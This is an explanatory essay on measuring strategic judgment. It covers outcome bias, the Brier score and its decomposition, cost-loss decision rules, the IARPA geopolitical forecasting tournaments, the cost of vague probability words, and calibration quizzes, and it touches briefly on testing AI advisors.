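# Measuring strategic judgment in human forecasters and AI advisors

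## What strategic judgment is, and how forecasts are scored

Strategic judgment is the ability to choose well among consequential courses of action under uncertainty, when feedback is late, noisy or absent. Chief executives, generals, ministers and their advisors all need it. Psychologists and management scholars have built tests of it, though usually of only one part of it, and they borrowed much of the math from weather forecasting. Researchers now give some of these tests to large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in words, because managers have begun to ask them for advice.

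Suppose a firm that makes coffee machines is deciding whether to start selling them in a neighbouring country. It first has to identify its options. Besides entering or staying out, it could license its design, buy a local rival, or sell in one city for a year and then reconsider. It also has to forecast what would follow from each option, including how local makers would respond. Then it has to weigh the possible outcomes, which depends on values. A 10% chance of bankruptcy may be tolerable to a founder with other income but intolerable to a town that depends on the factory, and no forecast can settle which of them is right. Choosing is a further step, since people can see the better option and still fail to commit money to it. Often a consultant or an AI model does part of this work for somebody else. Strategic advice is a recommendation to another person about such a choice, with or without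 explicit probabilities, and the adviser may have little idea how much loss the client can bear.

A person can be good at one of these things and poor at the rest. Someone may predict the rival's price cut to the week and never think of licensing the design. There are also different kinds of forecast. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay that introduces a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions by the reasoning they need: what will happen if a trend continues, what will happen if the firm does something familiar, what would happen if it did something it has never done, and what new business model would make a hoped-for future possible. To illustrate the step from trend to action, the essay describes a delivery company that notices customers with discount coupons buy more. An analyst could use coupons to predict purchases quite accurately, but if most of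 those customers would have bought anyway, sending coupons to everyone wastes money. The company needs a causal forecast, an estimate of how purchases would change if it sent the coupons and everything else stayed the same.

### Good decisions and good results

If the coffee-machine firm enters the market and loses its money, it may still have decided well. Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the chooser could have known at the time. As the decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet." A venture with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten. When a reckless venture with a 20% chance succeeds, as happens one time in five, the person who chose it gets a reputation for vision.

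People readily accept this but find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. They had every relevant fact that the physician had, so they learned nothing new about the choice from the patient's death.

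Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings after good and bad outcomes differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the different designs mean the two ranges are not strictly comparable. Even participants who thought the outcome should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher when it turned out well.

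Outcomes are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign of bad preparation, and that people can learn something about the odds from a run of similar decisions. But a single result is weak evidence. Suppose half of all executives are good choosers, whose ventures succeed 60% of the time, and half are poor ones, whose ventures succeed 40% of the time. One success raises the probability that an executive is a good chooser from 50% to 60%. Seven successes in ten raise it to about 84%, but few executives enter ten comparable markets, and the results may take years to arrive. *Can AI Do Strategy?* therefore calls for benchmarks, simulations and audits that could give credible evidence of decision quality sooner.

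### What a test has to show

A test of strategic judgment must be reliable, meaning that a person who takes it twice should score about the same. This is hard to achieve because people's judgments of the same case can vary. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 27 general practitioners read 45 patient descriptions and estimated the probability of heart failure. Five of the patients appeared twice, with no change in their details. In 62% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, but in 13% they were more than 20 points apart. A score based on only a few such estimates will vary as they do.

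Luck also reduces reliability. If accuracy in a forecasting tournament were mostly luck, this year's winners should fall back towards the average next year. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that superforecasters, the top 2% in a large American tournament, stayed highly accurate year after year.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very consistently but is no guide to who should run a company. The score must also reflect what the test is meant to measure. This is a concern when judges grade written business plans, because a fluent writer or language model may earn marks meant for sound reasoning. A test also needs predictive validity, which is the degree to which its scores predict performance outside the test. This requirement matters most to anyone choosing an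 adviser, and it is the hardest to check, because somebody has to follow the people or systems into real decisions and find a way to tell how well they did.

Judgment can be tested by comparing answers with what later happened (an outcome test) or by checking whether the answers fit one another (a coherence test). A coherence test is useful in strategy, where feedback is slow or missing, because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. If a consultant puts the chance that the entry will succeed at 70% and, ten minutes later, the chance that it will fail at 50%, the client can object immediately because at least one of the numbers must be wrong. But coherent answers can still all be wrong. A consultant who says 70% and 30% passes the test even if the true chance of success is 10%.

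Most of the studies of people that Mellers and colleagues review in their 2017 paper found weak links between coherence and accuracy, although they also cite experiments in which giving more weight to the coherent members of a group improved the group's combined forecast by more than 30% over a simple average. To test AI systems, Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, built 1,000 small artificial worlds in which arithmetic fixes the correct probability exactly, then questioned several models. One of them, Kev, came closer to the correct probabilities overall than a commercial service called Jev, but a coherence check alone would have favored Jev. When Chen and Li asked separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the sum of Kev's two answers missed 100% by 51 points on average, compared with 9 points for Jev.

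### The Brier score

Outcome tests need a rule for turning probabilities and events into a number. The usual one comes from a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that existing scoring schemes tempted forecasters to play the system by stating whatever would score well instead of what they believed. For a yes/no question his remedy comes down to

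(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score of a forecaster is the average over many questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Brier's original score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes/no question the two errors are always the same size, so the original score is exactly double the simple one. Brier's own example, a set of ten rain forecasts, scores 0.19 on the scale of 0 to 2, or 0.095 on the scale of 0 to 1. Publications sometimes confuse the two scales, so anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which one each study uses. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues score a forecaster who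 gave a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 2016. They write out both squared terms but print the total as 0.16, which is the value of one term. The correct sum is 0.32.

Brier's scheme does remove the temptation he worried about, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. She expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so her expected score is

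q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She has no control over q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain she is. The term (p − q)² is zero if she states exactly what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, as here, only stating a forecaster's true belief gives the best expected score.

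Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that a score based on the plain distance between p and o would favour forecasts of 0 and 1. The same forecaster, with her 70% belief, would expect an error of 0.42 if she reported 70% and 0.30 if she reported 100%, so she would learn to claim certainty.

### What goes into a score

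A single average hides the reason why one forecaster beats another. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into separate parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that all the 80% forecasts sit together, all the 20% forecasts sit together, and so on. Within a group, let p be the stated probability and q now be the share of events that happened. The algebra above applies again, and the group's average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Average over all the groups, weighting each by its size, and rearrange:

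Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average of (p − q)², the squared gap between what the forecaster said and how often it happened. Resolution is the average of (q − b)², where b is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. It is large when the forecaster's groups separate events that happen from events that do not. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends on the questions alone. (Meteorologists call calibration error "reliability", an unlucky name, since it has nothing to do with scoring alike twice.)

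For example, a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and four happen. She gives another five a 20% chance, and one happens. Eight of her forecasts score 0.04 and two score 0.64, for an average of 0.16. A colleague who gives all ten events a 50% chance scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, because her 80% events happened 80% of the time, her 20% events happened 20% of the time, and half of the ten events he put at 50% happened. The difference between their scores therefore comes entirely from resolution.

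| Stated for the two groups of five | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The overconfident forecaster who says 100% and 0% sorts the events as well as the woman who says 80% and 20%, and scores worse only because of the exaggeration. The one who says 20% and 80% has the events backwards and scores very badly, but his resolution is just as high because his numbers still divide the events into the same two groups. Anyone with his record could swap the numbers and get a score of 0.16. Zhu and Ebert write in their teaching material on forecast verification that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot supply resolution. No correction can reveal which events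 the man who always says 50% thought more likely. Repairing calibration also requires a long record of similar forecasts, which a strategist facing a one-off choice seldom has.

The decomposition also shows how an average can hide a serious fault. In a worked example by Kolassa, 64 forecasts have a score of 0.199, of which calibration error accounts for only 0.012. But the forecaster gave eight of the events no chance of happening, and two of them happened. If one of those two had been the firm's bankruptcy, the figure of 0.012 would have understated how serious the error was for the client.

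Raw scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because base-rate uncertainty can differ between them. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this uncertainty as a benchmark that a useful forecast should beat, since it equals the score of someone who states the base rate every time. The benchmark is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and about 0.02 for events that happen 2% of the time. A score of 0.03 on disasters that rare is therefore worse than the score from always stating the base rate, even though it looks impressive.

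Even the benchmark is hard to define for strategic questions. Murphy's method suits repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a tournament mixing elections, epidemics and stock indices has no natural base rate, because which answer counts as "yes" often depends on arbitrary wording. Suppose eight of ten unrelated questions resolve "yes". Base-rate uncertainty is 0.16. If four of those eight are reworded as their opposites ("Will he lose office?" for "Will he stay?"), it becomes 0.24. The Brier scores stay the same, since every forecast flips along with its question, but the split between calibration error and resolution can change. The overall score is therefore more reliable than its parts when the questions are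 mixed. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging over the possible ways of labelling the answers.

### From a probability to a choice

A forecast is worth something to a decision maker only if it can change what she does. Meteorologists have a simple model of when that happens. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, tell it through the fable. The villagers can run to the shepherd boy's aid, which costs them C in lost work whether or not there is a wolf. Or they can stay put, which costs nothing if there is no wolf and L, the lost sheep, if there is. If the probability of a wolf is p, staying put costs pL on average and running costs C. They should run when pL is greater than C, that is, when

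p > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give an example where protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act on any probability above 10%.

In the coffee machine example, the firm can line up a second supplier for 10 (in thousands, say), and it loses 100 if the main supplier fails without a replacement. It should therefore buy the protection if the probability of failure is above 10%. Revising that probability from 60% to 90% doesn't change the decision, but revising it from 5% to 15% does. The Brier score nevertheless gives more weight to the first revision. If 90% is right, a forecast of 60% adds 0.09 to the expected score, whereas if 15% is right, a forecast of 5% adds only 0.01. Yet only the smaller error hurts the firm, by leading it to accept an expected loss of 15 to save 10.

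The Brier score reflects how useful a forecast is across many different users. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the relevant theorem, by Mark Schervish. If users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 all receive the same forecast, and each has a loss of 1 at stake, the Brier score is twice the average expense they could have avoided with perfect foresight. That makes it a sensible measure when nobody knows who will use the forecast. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) defends the score on roughly these grounds, and offers a clipped version for cases where the plausible thresholds fall in a known range. The firm with the supplier problem, however, is just one such user, and it cares about forecasts near 10%.

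Real forecasting systems can change rank when they are scored on the decisions they lead to instead of on their forecasts. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one on frost protection, heat protection and the sale of wind power. Some differences between the models appeared only in the costs of the decisions, and the ranking could change even between similar tasks. They invented plausible cost figures and simulated decision makers who always follow the forecast, so the study shows that rankings can change, but not how often they do among real farmers.

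The wording of a question can also produce small differences near a threshold. In one of Chen and Li's artificial worlds, the correct probability was 69%. Jev put it at 84% when asked about the event directly and at 97% when asked to divide the probability between two options. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so answering was the better choice only above 90%. The 84% estimate therefore led to declining, with a penalty of 0.10, while the 97% estimate led to answering, with an expected penalty of 0.31. Across the 1,000 worlds, changing the format changed the action about a third of the time.

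The cost-loss rule leaves out a good deal of strategy. It takes the options and their costs as given, although finding a good second supplier may itself have taken strategic judgment. It also assumes that protection works completely. Suppose the second supplier depends on the same port, so that signing the contract lowers the chance of a ruinous stoppage only from 60% to 55%. The contract then saves 5 on average and costs 10, so the firm should decline it, even though 60% is far above the threshold. The decision depends on how much the action reduces the risk, which an accurate forecast of the risk alone does not show. Covering crops has no effect on the frost, but entering a market changes what rivals do, so a firm needs one forecast for entering and another for staying out. Only the forecast for the option it chooses can be checked against what happens.

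An adviser who tells the firm that the risk is 15% lets it apply its own threshold, and anyone can score the forecast at the end of the year. If the adviser just says "sign the second supplier", they have chosen a threshold for the firm, perhaps without noticing, and have given no probability to score with Brier's formula.

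## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments and what they found

Political experts seldom state probabilities, so hardly any record of their accuracy existed until the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to build one in the 1980s. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them. Many of his questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth rate would rise, fall or stay about the same. He compared the experts with chance, which he likened to a chimpanzee throwing darts and which gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. He also compared them with simple algorithms that assume events will keep happening as often as they have in the past. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

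The experts had trouble beating the algorithms on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and fit their approach to the problem. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), foxes did a little better than chance and hedgehogs did worse.

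Reviewers often retold the book as proof that experts know no more than chimpanzees. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, though Tetlock himself has come close to it when talking about distant events. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, he said that hardly anyone forecasting five years out does much better than the chimpanzee, and that those who do are no better than simple extrapolation. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether a hedgehog who learned to think like a fox would become more accurate.

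### The IARPA tournaments

In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but after the invasion it became clear that Iraq had none. Partly in response, the agencies set up a research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). From 2011 to 2015 IARPA ran a yearly forecasting tournament for five university-based teams, which recruited their own forecasters and combined their answers however they liked. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin.

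Each year forecasters chose from among 100 to 150 questions that the agencies considered relevant to national security. Examples included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Most questions had a yes or no answer. Others had three to five possible answers or required a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another occurs. In the first two years a question stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their forecasts as often as they wished.

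The forecasters were an unusual group of volunteers. Entrants had to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Of those who entered, 83% were men and 64% had some postgraduate training. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy.

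The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. After the first year, it took the five best forecasters from each of 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. It uses Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, on which someone who always answers 50% to yes/no questions gets 0.5.

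| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so they could improve their raw average by choosing easy ones. But the superforecasters also led by a wide margin when the researchers compared people question by question.

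Superforecasters kept their lead from year to year, which is good evidence of skill. Where that skill came from is less clear, because the project promoted all of its best performers at once and left no equally good group in ordinary teams for comparison. Nobody can therefore say how much of the later advantage came from talent and how much from working with other talented people.

In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that good forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and on a test of whether people look for evidence against their own beliefs. The best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often forecasters updated their forecasts. These are again correlations, and people who update often probably also read more news, which may partly explain their accuracy.

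### Training, teams and aggregation

Training is the part of the project that an organisation could most easily copy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that a module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four tournaments, which ran for about nine months each. The project chose at random who received the module, so the improvement is unlikely to be the result of keener people signing up for it. An earlier version that taught people to imagine more scenarios helped less than one that taught them to reason about probabilities.

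Much of the advice concerned reference classes, groups of similar cases whose past frequency gives a starting point. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with Iraq. By their count, 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East, about 17%, had weapons of mass destruction at the time of the invasion. An analyst who started from that figure would have needed strong evidence to come close to certainty, and they found no record that the agencies had considered such a figure. The module also covered overconfidence, averaging several estimates, and many other topics, and the experiment cannot show which parts worked.

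Teams helped more than training did. In the middle weeks of a question, untrained people in ordinary teams had scores 18% better than untrained people working alone, while training improved the scores of people working alone by 8%. Teams did better than people working alone in all four years. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because people who work alone make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in an average, while team members can persuade each other of the same mistake. In the first year, the project also had some people work alone but see the spread of everyone else's forecasts. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts and worse than teams. Team members who wrote more comments were slightly more accurate.

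The project then combined the individual forecasts. It converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean, and raised the result to a power a that it estimated from past data:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

Suppose three people put the chance that a president will lose power at 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, or 71%. Raising that to the power a = 1.5 gives odds of 3.74, or 79%. The higher estimate makes sense if the three know different things. One may have read the polls, another may know the army and the third the constitution, and if all three lean the same way, together they have better evidence than any of them alone. If they had all read the same article, the extra confidence would be a mistake.

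The algorithm also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records. It did up to 60% better than a plain average of a control group's forecasts. Of almost a million of these combined forecasts, 86% were on the right side of 50%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the questions were about whether something dramatic would happen within a few months, and "no" is usually a safe answer to those.

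The four tournaments together show that accuracy on short-range political questions is a stable skill that training and teamwork can improve. How far ahead people can forecast accurately varies. Tetlock said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead.

### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as favourable odds. Friedman, Baker and colleagues open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this episode and ask whether foreign-policy forecasts contain enough information to justify using numbers. Many analysts think they don't, and argue that the difference between 60% and 70% is only a gut feeling.

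The team took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category, and recalculated the Brier scores. Two categories correspond roughly to reports that say "we judge" that something is or is not so. Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence. Official guidelines have offered seven since 2015, from "remote" to "almost certain". If forecasters' fine distinctions were only noise, rounding would not worsen the scores, and it could even improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The table shows how much worse the scores became on the median question.

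| Forecasters | Seven official categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the forecast scores 0.0004 on a scale of 0 to 1. With three categories, the forecast becomes 16.7% and scores 0.028, which is 70 times worse but still small. A decision maker may care about that difference more than the score suggests. A firm that should line up a second supplier if the risk of failure is above 10% can act on a forecast of 2% or 25%, but it can't tell what to do from "low confidence", which covers both.

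Rounding to the official seven categories, on the other hand, reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The case for replacing the categories with numbers is therefore modest if readers understand the words as the guidelines define them. Friedman and colleagues assumed this, because they rounded existing numbers and did not give anyone a report to read. But readers disagree widely. In research that Mellers and colleagues cite, the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Kennedy's generals lost more information through such differences in interpretation than the rounding exercise can measure.

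### The claim about intelligence analysts

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in the tournament had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. The claim has become famous, usually with "superforecasters" in place of "top forecasters", but the evidence behind it is complicated.

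Analysts also made forecasts in a prediction market on the government's classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 on a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 60%. This one used points instead of money. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, compared the market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 and found that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate.

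That method pooled ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Both are managers at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They write that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and admit that the company's website had added to the confusion. They also do not know what Ignatius saw. When his article appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

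A further objection is that the project and the analysts combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review published by the research consultancy Arb, points out that the project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The large advantage appeared only with the algorithm that weighted people by their records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. The researchers picked that algorithm after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

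This is a strong objection to the popular version of the claim. If both groups do equally well in a market, the algorithm probably accounts for much of the 34.7%, but nobody has applied the same algorithm to the analysts' own forecasts, so its exact share is unknown. Good Judgment replies that when superforecasters got their own market the following year, it was about as accurate as the winning algorithm, but that comparison included no analysts. It is still surprising that volunteers without security clearances at least matched people who had them. The result is weaker evidence about expertise, because analysts may have been trading on questions outside their specialities, such as a Horn of Africa specialist trading on the price of the rouble.

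Comparing forecasters with written intelligence reports is harder still, because the reports contain few numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked five analysts who had not worked on the reports to estimate the probability each forecast was meant to convey. The classified prediction market was more accurate than the reports, as judged by these estimates. Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts may have mixed in their own opinions. Analysts whose personal forecasts were more accurate also gave more accurate estimates for the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' own accuracy at least as much as that of the reports.

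### Longer horizons and faster change

Most strategic decisions have consequences that last longer than 102 days. Tetlock had asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The questions covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the scale of 0 to 1, against 0.057 for the others. Nearly all of the difference came from resolution, meaning that the specialists were better at distinguishing countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers, such as Pakistan, from those that would not, such as Sweden. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no clear difference.

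Tetlock and colleagues present this result as proof that long-range forecasting skill is possible, and claim little more. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation, and 34 took part in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status.

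The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Specialists put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the others. The specialists scored better because no war occurred. If one had broken out before 2007, their average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. This sensitivity to a single event is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use accuracy scores to choose advisers on rare disasters.

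In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran a much larger test. Its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, explains that the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025. On these, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

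Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the algorithm that continues the trend.

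The two groups had similar averages, but superforecasters were closer on green technology and experts were closer on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. On four questions, covering three language model benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the medal alone, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four questions are not really independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all of them wrong.

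Most later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions made over the previous 18 months, including his own from a panel he joined in August 2025. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. By September, AI had solved 94%. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

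Expertise did not guarantee accurate forecasts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline is somewhat biased towards finding ones that were too low, because these can fail as soon as AI passes them, whereas forecasts that are too high fail only when time runs out. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Still, the misses on mathematics and coding were large enough to leave little doubt that those forecasts were too low. Todd explains that his own earlier forecasts were too low partly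 because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That kind of caution works well for questions such as whether a dictator will fall by June, but it may be a handicap in a field that is speeding up. In 2022, technicalities and colleagues had already suggested, with 40% confidence, that machine-learning experts who enjoy forecasting might be better guides to AI than generalists.

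In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. Someone choosing an adviser on long-term risks therefore cannot use the accuracy scores to decide which of those estimates to believe.

### Predictions without decisions

None of these contests scored forecasters on decisions. Someone who gave Berlusconi's fall a 90% chance did not have to decide whether to sell Italian bonds or how large a loss would be tolerable. IARPA also supplied the questions, so forecasters did not have to work out which events mattered. Each question also had to be narrow enough for a referee to settle later. In his 2015 class, Tetlock acknowledged that policy debates are about larger matters and proposed using clusters of small questions that together bear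 on a big one.

Superforecasters' skill seems to extend somewhat beyond forecasting. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2017 that superforecasters matched or beat other forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of consistency, discrimination and coherence. But these are also tests of judgment, and they don't directly measure whether superforecasters make better choices.

Decision makers also need causal forecasts, but the tournaments included few of them. Tetlock's early work suggests that these may be the hardest forecasts to keep free of ideology. In the 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say that it would, and liberals that it would not. Their answers followed their politics so closely that the question could have been an item in a test of ideology. No outcome will ever show who was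 right, or what would have happened if a government or firm had chosen an option it rejected.

The intelligence agencies made little use of the forecasts they had paid for. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the classified market, whose funding ended in 2020. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the reasons, most of whom had ties to forecasting projects. Of those interviewed, 60% blamed bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career incentive to use the market, 56% said the intended users lacked interest in probabilities, and 48% cited a lack of awareness that the market was accurate.

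## Calibration tests and the forecasts of company managers

Forecasting tournaments take months to score, and few participants have to act on their own forecasts. Psychologists have a quicker test for one part of forecasting skill, calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. The test can use questions with answers in an encyclopedia, so it can be scored the same day. Economists later gave a version of it to company managers. Because public companies have to disclose what they invest and borrow, the economists could compare managers' scores with their real choices.

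### Quizzes and ranges

The simplest calibration test is a quiz. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, includes a typical question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal? The person picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After many questions, the tester groups the answers by stated probability and counts how many in each group are right. Suppose a woman gives 60 answers a probability of 60% and gets 36 of them right, then gives another 40 a probability of 90% and gets 30 right. She is perfectly calibrated at 60%, but when she states 90%, only 75% of her answers are right. Her average confidence is 72% and her share of right answers is 66%, so overall she is overconfident by 6 percentage points.

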